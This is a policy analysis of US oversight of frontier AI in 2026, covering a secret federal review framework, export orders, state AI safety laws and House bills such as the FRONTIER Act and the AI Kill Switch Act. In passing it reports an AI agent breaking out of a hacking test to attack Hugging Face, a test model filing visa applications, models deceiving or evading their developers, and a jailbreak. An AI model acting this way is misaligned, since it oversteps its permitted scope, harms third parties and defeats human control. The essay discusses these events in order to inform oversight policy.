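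Under the framework, a developer can ask for that decision while the model is still in development. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The limit was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). The developer also works with officials to choose "trusted partners", which get the model early and can use it to better secure critical infrastructure.

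Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to the trusted partners, though news reports usually describe them as coming before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to banks and hospitals on September 1. Officials could have it from August 2. If the banks and hospitals then spend three weeks fixing the flaws it finds, the public gets the model on September 22, which is 51 days after the government did. The order doesn't limit how long the trusted partners can have a model before the public does. The law firm Skadden suggested in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that developers consider building the government's 30 days into their release schedules.

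Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order also contains the standard clause denying anyone a right to enforce it in court.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone, but on June 26, two weeks after the export order, it released them only to a small group of partners. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the change "bad news" and said the government had requested it. Adam Conner quotes the announcement in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, along with a July 8 Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI launched the models broadly on July 9.

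Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list of partners. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the federal government vetted the partners, while OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government they were participating. OpenAI added that it did not think this kind of process should become the "long-term default".

The Congressional Research Service notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give Commerce's standards institute access to major models for testing before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Commerce announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. Officials went further with GPT-5.6 and asked OpenAI to keep a finished model from the public. The request came five weeks before the framework was due, so OpenAI had no written procedure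 to follow.

### What is known about the framework

A White House official said on August 3 that the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies reviewed the framework in Washington, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that day that the White House did not plan to release it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

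*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would exempt cheaper "open" models, whose weights anyone can download. The exemption spares small developers a review they may not be able to afford, but it could become a serious gap in oversight. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* points out that researchers have already used open models to reproduce some of the bug-finding methods of Anthropic's Mythos.

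The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on October 13, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). No one appears to have reported its publication by early December.

The White House has not released a list of participants either. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part. Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, as Forlini reports. There seems to be no public record of which models released since August the NSA tested, how long the tests took or whether officials asked for a delay.

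On September 29, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed a second voluntary arrangement, a two-page accord that Trump called morally binding. The companies promised internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December they agreed to hire the auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord concerns how companies supervise themselves and does not replace the government's review.

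### Whether this is licensing in practice

Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. In his view, these steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. He thinks the export order on Anthropic's models showed every other developer what might happen if it refused. He also worries that, without public rules, officials could play favorites, for example by naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee.

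Critics with other politics reached a similar conclusion earlier. *What Should Be Done* (2026), which the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, called the program a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and said that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Saif Khan, who had defended Biden's reporting rule before Congress as an information-gathering exercise, told Politico that the government was using an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" (PYMNTS).

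Defenders reply first that participation is voluntary. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) describes the order as giving the government an "early look" at certain models and stresses the disclaimer about licensing. Conner overstates the legal point by calling the export order a stark contradiction of that disclaimer. The disclaimer covers only what section 3 authorizes, and section 5 preserves all of agencies' powers under other laws. Commerce acted under export law, so Trump's disclaimer did not rule out what it did. But a developer that read the disclaimer on June 2 could reasonably have expected not to need a license on June 12.

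Speed is the best argument for informal review. OpenAI's customers waited 13 days for GPT-5.6, while Commerce had not finished Biden's reporting rule after almost 15 months. Officials can also change an informal test as soon as models improve. This supports keeping the test flexible, but it is a poor reason not to publish a framework that is already written.

### What happens to a company that declines

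An American developer would break no rule by releasing a new model to the public without telling officials, even if it expected the NSA to treat the model as covered. The order imposes no duty, sets no penalty and cites no particular statute. Just Security argues that courts would immediately stop any attempt to require permits on that basis.

The government would then have to use some other law. It could demand the developer's test results under section 4555 of the DPA. That demand would be fairly easy to defend but would not stop the release. The government could also refuse to buy the model. A supply-chain risk designation would be harder to justify, because the Pentagon would have to show a risk of sabotage or manipulation, and skipping a voluntary review is weak evidence of either.

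An export letter would do the most damage. Commerce's legal theory for controlling access to a running model is weak, but the developer would have to stop serving foreigners, and perhaps everyone, until it won in court or settled. A large company could lose weeks of worldwide sales even if it eventually won, so it has a strong reason to hand over the model for 30 days. The threat is much weaker against a developer that publishes its weights, because the export rules don't cover published software.

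No developer is publicly known to have refused a review, so this remains a prediction. Officials had reportedly tested and approved Fable 5 before its release, so the June order is not quite such a case. Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer can cooperate with testing and still lose its product. In that respect the arrangement is worse for companies than ordinary licensing, which gives an applicant stated criteria, a decision it can rely on and usually a way to appeal.

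Companies may also have their own reasons to take part. The Council on Foreign Relations expected leading developers to cooperate, if only to avoid more intrusive regulation later, and a company that agrees for that reason is still making a choice. OpenAI's acceptance of the GPT-5.6 delay is harder to explain that way, because the company openly disliked the delay and agreed to it two weeks after Commerce had shut down a competitor's best models. "Licensing in practice" fairly describes what happened to OpenAI that summer, but whether it describes later releases depends on decisions that the government has not disclosed.

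The administration has continued to issue warnings without backing them with new rules. Its task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first official meeting on October 15, after learning that an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. Its leaders told companies that "delayed notification" of incidents "will not be tolerated". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. Emil Michael, one of the task force's leaders, wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic and will now build the system through which companies report breaches and jailbreaks.

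### Who can see the rules

Security is a good reason to keep the test itself secret. An attacker who knew which hacking tasks the NSA considered dangerous would have a list of techniques worth trying. A developer who knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it, much as Nvidia designed chips to fit under published limits.

That reason does not apply to rules on how long officials keep a model, who may use it or how a company can object to a decision. The order classifies the test but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the administration would not "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified. The White House did publish the September accord, its other voluntary arrangement with most of the same companies.

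Rival developers need an invitation to see the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the previews, although Forlini's sources saw some smaller companies at the August meeting. An excluded company cannot plan for a review whose terms it has not read, or tell whether a larger competitor got better terms. In September, more than 25 groups from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework.

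Independent researchers may receive test assessments "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to officials. Without access to the test itself, researchers cannot check whether it measures real hacking ability. Allied governments do not know whether they can be trusted partners. The European Union declined to comment to Axios, and Britain did not respond. The issue matters particularly to Britain because its AI Security Institute lost access to Anthropic's models in June. In October, Conner listed sharing models with foreign governments as a question that was still open.

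Biden's 2023 order and the 2024 proposal to implement it would also have kept companies' reports confidential, but the thresholds and reporting duties were public, and anyone could comment on the proposed rule.

### Freedom of information and Congress

A Freedom of Information Act request for the test or its threshold would almost certainly fail, because both are classified. The act's exemption for business secrets covers most of what developers submit, and a 1959 law lets the NSA withhold information about its activities.

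The framework is a better target for a request because it is apparently unclassified and, since the government wrote it, is not a company's trade secret. The act also requires agencies to make available the policy statements they have adopted. A requester would do best to ask the Treasury or the Department of Homeland Security, because the act does not cover the president's immediate staff. The agencies could reply that the framework is an arrangement with companies and not a policy, or that parts of it would reveal how the NSA works. A lawsuit over those arguments could easily last longer than the framework.

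Congress has more power to get the document but no automatic right to it. Export law and the COINS Act require the executive to report certain matters to Congress. The framework has no statute of its own to impose such a duty, and the order does not create one. Committees can still hold hearings, issue subpoenas or attach conditions to funding.

So far, members of Congress have mostly written letters and complained. Several senators asked the administration for information about the framework, according to Conner, who wants hearings on it and on the GPT-5.6 delay. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that lawmakers had attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. Some members have introduced bills to write powers over advanced models into law. In July, the Congressional Research Service advised Congress to consider whether to keep relying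 on voluntary cooperation or to require testing before release. It also noted that the order does not define a covered frontier model. The definition now depends on the classified threshold, so members of Congress have to ask the officials who run the reviews which models are covered.

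## What security law reaches and misses, compared with laws written for AI

Three states have passed laws for the most capable AI models, and two bills in the House of Representatives would create federal ones. Applying national security law and these AI laws to the same problems is the clearest way to see what the AI laws would change.

### Five cases under the security statutes

Each security statute has a trigger, a fact that must exist before officials can use it. The DPA requires a link to national defense, and ECRA requires an export or a transfer within a foreign country. CFIUS can review a deal only if it involves a foreign investor, and the outbound rules apply only when an American invests in a company from a country of concern. IEEPA requires both a declared emergency over a mainly foreign threat and a foreign interest in the transaction.

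The table assumes that the developer is American and has no foreign investors, except in the last case.

| Case | DPA | ECRA | CFIUS | Outbound rules | IEEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biased hiring model** | No link to defense | No export | No | No | No foreign threat |
| **American asks a US model for weapons help** | Can demand test results | No export | No | No | No foreign party |
| **Open weights published online** | Can demand reports, not stop the release | Excluded as published | No | No | Probably exempt as informational material |
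| **US lab's agents break out of a test** | Can demand reports | Only if something controlled leaves the country | No | No | No foreign party |
| **Chinese firm rents US chips abroad** | Can demand reports from US suppliers | License needed above 12 million TPP | No | No, renting is not investing | Could ban it after declaring an emergency |

Suppose an employer in Ohio uses an American model to rank job applicants, and the model marks down women. No foreigner is involved, and even the DPA's broad definition of national defense does not cover fair hiring. The security statutes therefore do not apply, however many applicants miss out on jobs. Ordinary law still does, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate, whatever tool they use. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) also lists state and city rules on AI in employment,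 including New York City's bias audit requirement.

In the second case, an American asks a chatbot how to grow a dangerous virus. If a Canadian in the next room asked the same question, Commerce could at least argue, as it did in June, that giving access was an export, but it can't argue that about the American. Officials could use the DPA to demand test results from the developer, but not to make it improve its safeguards. Bullock and colleagues point to a separate criminal law against knowingly trying to develop biological weapons. The user could go to prison under that law, but it does not regulate the model.

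BIS created the export exclusion for published software, so it could narrow the exclusion to bring open weights under export controls. A developer could then argue, as the plaintiff successfully did before the *Bernstein* panel, that the government may not require a license to publish. Even if the government won, a new rule could not retrieve weights that people had already downloaded.

An example of the fourth case became public in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of hacking ability. An American company's software had attacked a platform that also operates in the United States, so the foreign triggers were missing. Federal computer crime law punishes people who intentionally break into systems, so it is hard to apply when no person decided to do it. Bullock and colleagues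 found one emergency power that might apply without a foreign party, section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934. It lets the president seize or shut down electronic devices, possibly including servers, in a national emergency, but they thought a president was unlikely to use it for AI.

Security law fits the last case best. The November chip rule covers large rentals abroad, and the government could probably use IEEPA to stop rentals inside the United States too, because the customer is foreign. Four of the five laws depend on some foreign element. The DPA does not, but the power in it that suits AI safety only lets officials collect information. If a danger is entirely domestic, officials can learn about it but have no clear power to stop it. In June Commerce got around this limit by restricting foreign users, which led Anthropic to shut its models down for Americans as well.

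### What the states require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three require large developers to report serious incidents and to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. California allows 15 days for most reports, while New York allows 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that only Illinois requires outside audits. Those audits start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

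These laws apply based on the size of the model and the developer, regardless of users' nationality. A developer covered by SB 53 must explain how it assesses the risk that its model will help someone make a biological weapon, even if every customer is American. It must also publish a report on a new model by the time of its release, whether it sells access or gives the weights away.

The three states' AI laws also have gaps. They concern catastrophes, so they don't cover the biased hiring model. Nor do they cover the Chinese firm renting chips in Malaysia, unless it becomes a large developer doing business in one of those states. California might not have learned of the OpenAI breakout, because SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, although a separate provision covers some models that deceive their developers. The laws rely mainly on disclosure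 and fines, so California could not use SB 53 to keep a model off the market, even after reading an alarming report about it.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's reporting order. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers, each with the duties of the tier below:

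- Every covered developer would publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks when releasing it, and report critical safety incidents to Commerce.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a developer would also hire a verification organization licensed by Commerce.

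The auditor would check whether a company follows its own framework, while the verification organization would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Honest experts could easily disagree about that, so the result would depend heavily on the rules Commerce wrote.

The FRONTIER Act would cover the breakout better than SB 53 does, because it would make any loss of control of a covered model a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt. But after the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the bill to include explicit language on containment (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

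Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) goes beyond disclosure. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must also do one of several listed things, such as helping with a weapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The Secretary could limit an order to certain uses or people. An order would work on open weights only before publication, since it would not bind people who had already downloaded them.

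### The June order under the new rules

If the FRONTIER Act had been law in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have had to determine, at least provisionally, that Fable 5 presented a risk on that scale. He might have been able to do so if the jailbreak produced a working cyber weapon, as David Sacks said it did. The few minor, known software flaws that Anthropic described would not have supported that determination.

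Lutnick would also have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why there was no time. The order would have had to state its basis and the conditions for ending it. Four congressional committees would have received a copy within three days. Anthropic could have requested a hearing, seen the information Commerce relied on, and made Commerce prove that its evidence was adequate.

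But Anthropic would not have reached a judge quickly. The Secretary would have had 30 days to decide after the hearing request, and courts could not review a provisional order until a final one was issued, except for claims that the law itself was unconstitutional. A provisional order can last 45 days, so Commerce could have shut the models down for 18 days without any court examining its evidence. The duty to publish covers final orders and withdrawals, so the public might not have seen Commerce's explanation until the shutdown ended.

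The table compares this power with an export letter and with the state laws.

| | Export letter under ECRA | FRONTIER emergency order | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | No defined level of capability | Imminent risk of a catastrophe of a stated size | Duties listed in the statute |
| **Notice** | None required | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time | Companies know their duties in advance |
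| **Appeal** | No APA review | Hearing, then a federal court in Washington once the order is final | The state must go to court to collect a fine |
| **Publication** | None required | Final orders and withdrawals, with redactions | Companies publish their frameworks |
| **New president** | Can withdraw it or send another | Power remains, but the Secretary need not use it | No direct effect |

The bill would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If an official used another law for that reason, a developer could sue to stop the action. The bill would therefore block a repeat of the June order if Commerce gave the same reasons that Sacks gave in public. It might not block an order meant to keep a model from Chinese military intelligence, which is closer to the reason in Lutnick's letter. The Pentagon's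 supply-chain designations would probably also survive, because they rested on distrust of a supplier, not catastrophic risk.

A future administration could neglect the FRONTIER Act, as Commerce neglected the AI Diffusion Rule. As a partial remedy, the bill would let participating state attorneys general sue companies that broke the reporting and verification rules, for up to $1 million a day, even if the Justice Department did nothing. They could not issue emergency orders. Commerce could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, so a model that was dangerous with less compute than the threshold would stay outside the law until Congress amended it.

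### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a narrower bill on July 23. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The power would apply in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend (Rozen, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026).

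Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill applies only if training costs more than $100 million in computing at American cloud prices. An operator that offers the system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. At an assumed $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of its full speed, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, a little less than the FRONTIER threshold. The revenue test could exclude new models. If "system" means a particular model, one released this week has no revenue from last year, and Fable 5 would not have been covered in June. If it means a whole product such as Claude, this problem disappears.

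Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breakout, but the bill might not cover it. Broadband Breakfast points out that a reportable incident must happen outside "structured testing" and involve a system offered to third parties, while the attack began in a test of a model OpenAI had not released. The testing exception is reasonable because testers provoke bad behavior deliberately and should not have to report every success. But an agent that attacks another company's computers has gone outside the test, and the bill would be stronger if its text made clear that the exception does not apply to such attacks.

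A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, calls the idea behind the bill bad policy inspired by science fiction. The July breakout weakens that objection, although it does not show that a shutdown order would arrive in time.

### What scholars make of the substitution

Kristen Eichensehr and Cathy Hwang named this trend in *National Security Creep in Corporate Transactions* (2023). They studied CFIUS and similar reviews abroad and found that governments were treating more and more business deals as security matters. They argue that this makes the courts' traditional deference to the executive harder to justify, because it is less obvious that only security officials can judge claims about a company's data or its place in a technology race. Later events fit their account, particularly Treasury's proposal to ban investment in all Chinese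 AI developers. Congress also expanded officials' power, which the word "creep" can obscure. In 2018 it widened CFIUS's jurisdiction and exempted export controls from APA review.

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out securitization theory, a broader account of how security labels work. If a leader presents something as a threat to survival and the audience accepts this, the leader can take measures that normal politics would not allow. The theory is about what calling something a threat permits, whether or not the threat is real, and for that reason Wæver generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics.

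The June order closely matches the first half of the theory. Commerce cited national security and used a letter to do what would normally require a rule with public comment. The second half, in which the audience accepts the claim, fits less well. Cybersecurity experts and members of Congress from both parties challenged the order, and Commerce withdrew it. The theory also fits ECRA poorly, because Commerce routinely skips comment under that law and needs no emergency to do so.

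The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) makes a related practical objection, that officials can also use reviews and export controls to discipline a company they dislike. The think tank would rather put the effort into repairing software and hardening networks, since it expects open models to match Mythos within about a year. That is sensible for cyberattacks, where a faster patch defeats the attacker, but it helps less against a model that assists with a biological weapon.

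Bullock and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI take a middle position. Because new legislation might be years away, they thought any federal oversight in the meantime would have to use existing powers. This argument supports using those powers as a stopgap, and it weakens each year that officials rely on them without asking Congress for better ones.

Defenders of the security route can also cite speed and expertise, the basis of Posner and Vermeule's case for deference. Speed matters when models improve every few months. Passing a statute also does not guarantee clear rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it. Similarly, there is no agreed way to measure "loss of control", which both House bills rely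 on.

The claim about expertise is weaker. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, puts the staff of Commerce's AI testing center at roughly 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, but the government has not shown that this knowledge shaped the June order. Rasser proposes an independent agency that could check an urgent claim within 72 hours and then, for example, require a patch, limit access or, in the worst cases, order a temporary shutdown. The proposal keeps most of the speed that defenders value, but its weakness is staffing. An agency the size of Commerce's center could not test every leading model and also answer emergencies.

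### Whether security law delays legislation or prepares it

Security measures can reduce the pressure on Congress to act. After the June order ended in a settlement, customers could use their models again and no court had ruled, so nobody urgently needed a statute. The informal reviews that critics call licensing in practice give the White House another reason not to want a statute. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the administration was skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

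Graylin and Rosenwasser write that if policymakers see AI mainly as a race with China, rules at home look like unilateral disarmament. But they point out that China already requires a security assessment before a public launch, and that more than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. China's experience shows that prior review and a fast-moving industry can coexist, though China's rules also enforce political censorship, which no American law could copy.

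Congress's record suggests that laws written for AI are slow to pass. A 2024 Senate bill would have created an AI safety review office (U.S. Congress). In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing of AI systems by the Department of Energy before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Neither became law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

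But Congress has also failed for years to pass a general data privacy law, even though no security program substituted for one, so its slowness on AI needs no special explanation. The most visible obstacle to the FRONTIER Act is a dispute over state laws. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers, which would displace most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but argued that it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law.

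On November 19 Trahan published a new summary of the bill, under which federal law would override only weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in place. No revised bill text had followed by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their leadership, also opposes a federal limit on how strict state laws can be and is drafting his own testing and audit bill.

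There is good evidence that executive action can prepare the way for legislation. Congress turned the outbound investment program into the COINS Act, and CFIUS began under an executive order. The FRONTIER Act uses the compute threshold from Biden's order, and its requirement for written findings and time limits seems to respond to the June shutdown. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* linked the timing of the earlier draft to both Trump's June order on AI security and the Illinois legislature's vote on SB 315. DLA Piper found that the draft's main safety provisions borrowed heavily from the state laws. The states may therefore have done more than the security measures to prepare the way for a federal law. The July breakout mattered too, since Representative Erin Houchin cited it in a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan when she and her colleagues introduced the bill.

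Security measures seem to lead to statutes most easily when they concern foreign countries. Members of both parties supported limits on American money going to China, and Congress already had a working program to copy. Biden's reporting duty, which applied to American developers, ended with his presidency. The two House bills would restore federal reporting in a different form, but both will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless they become law first.
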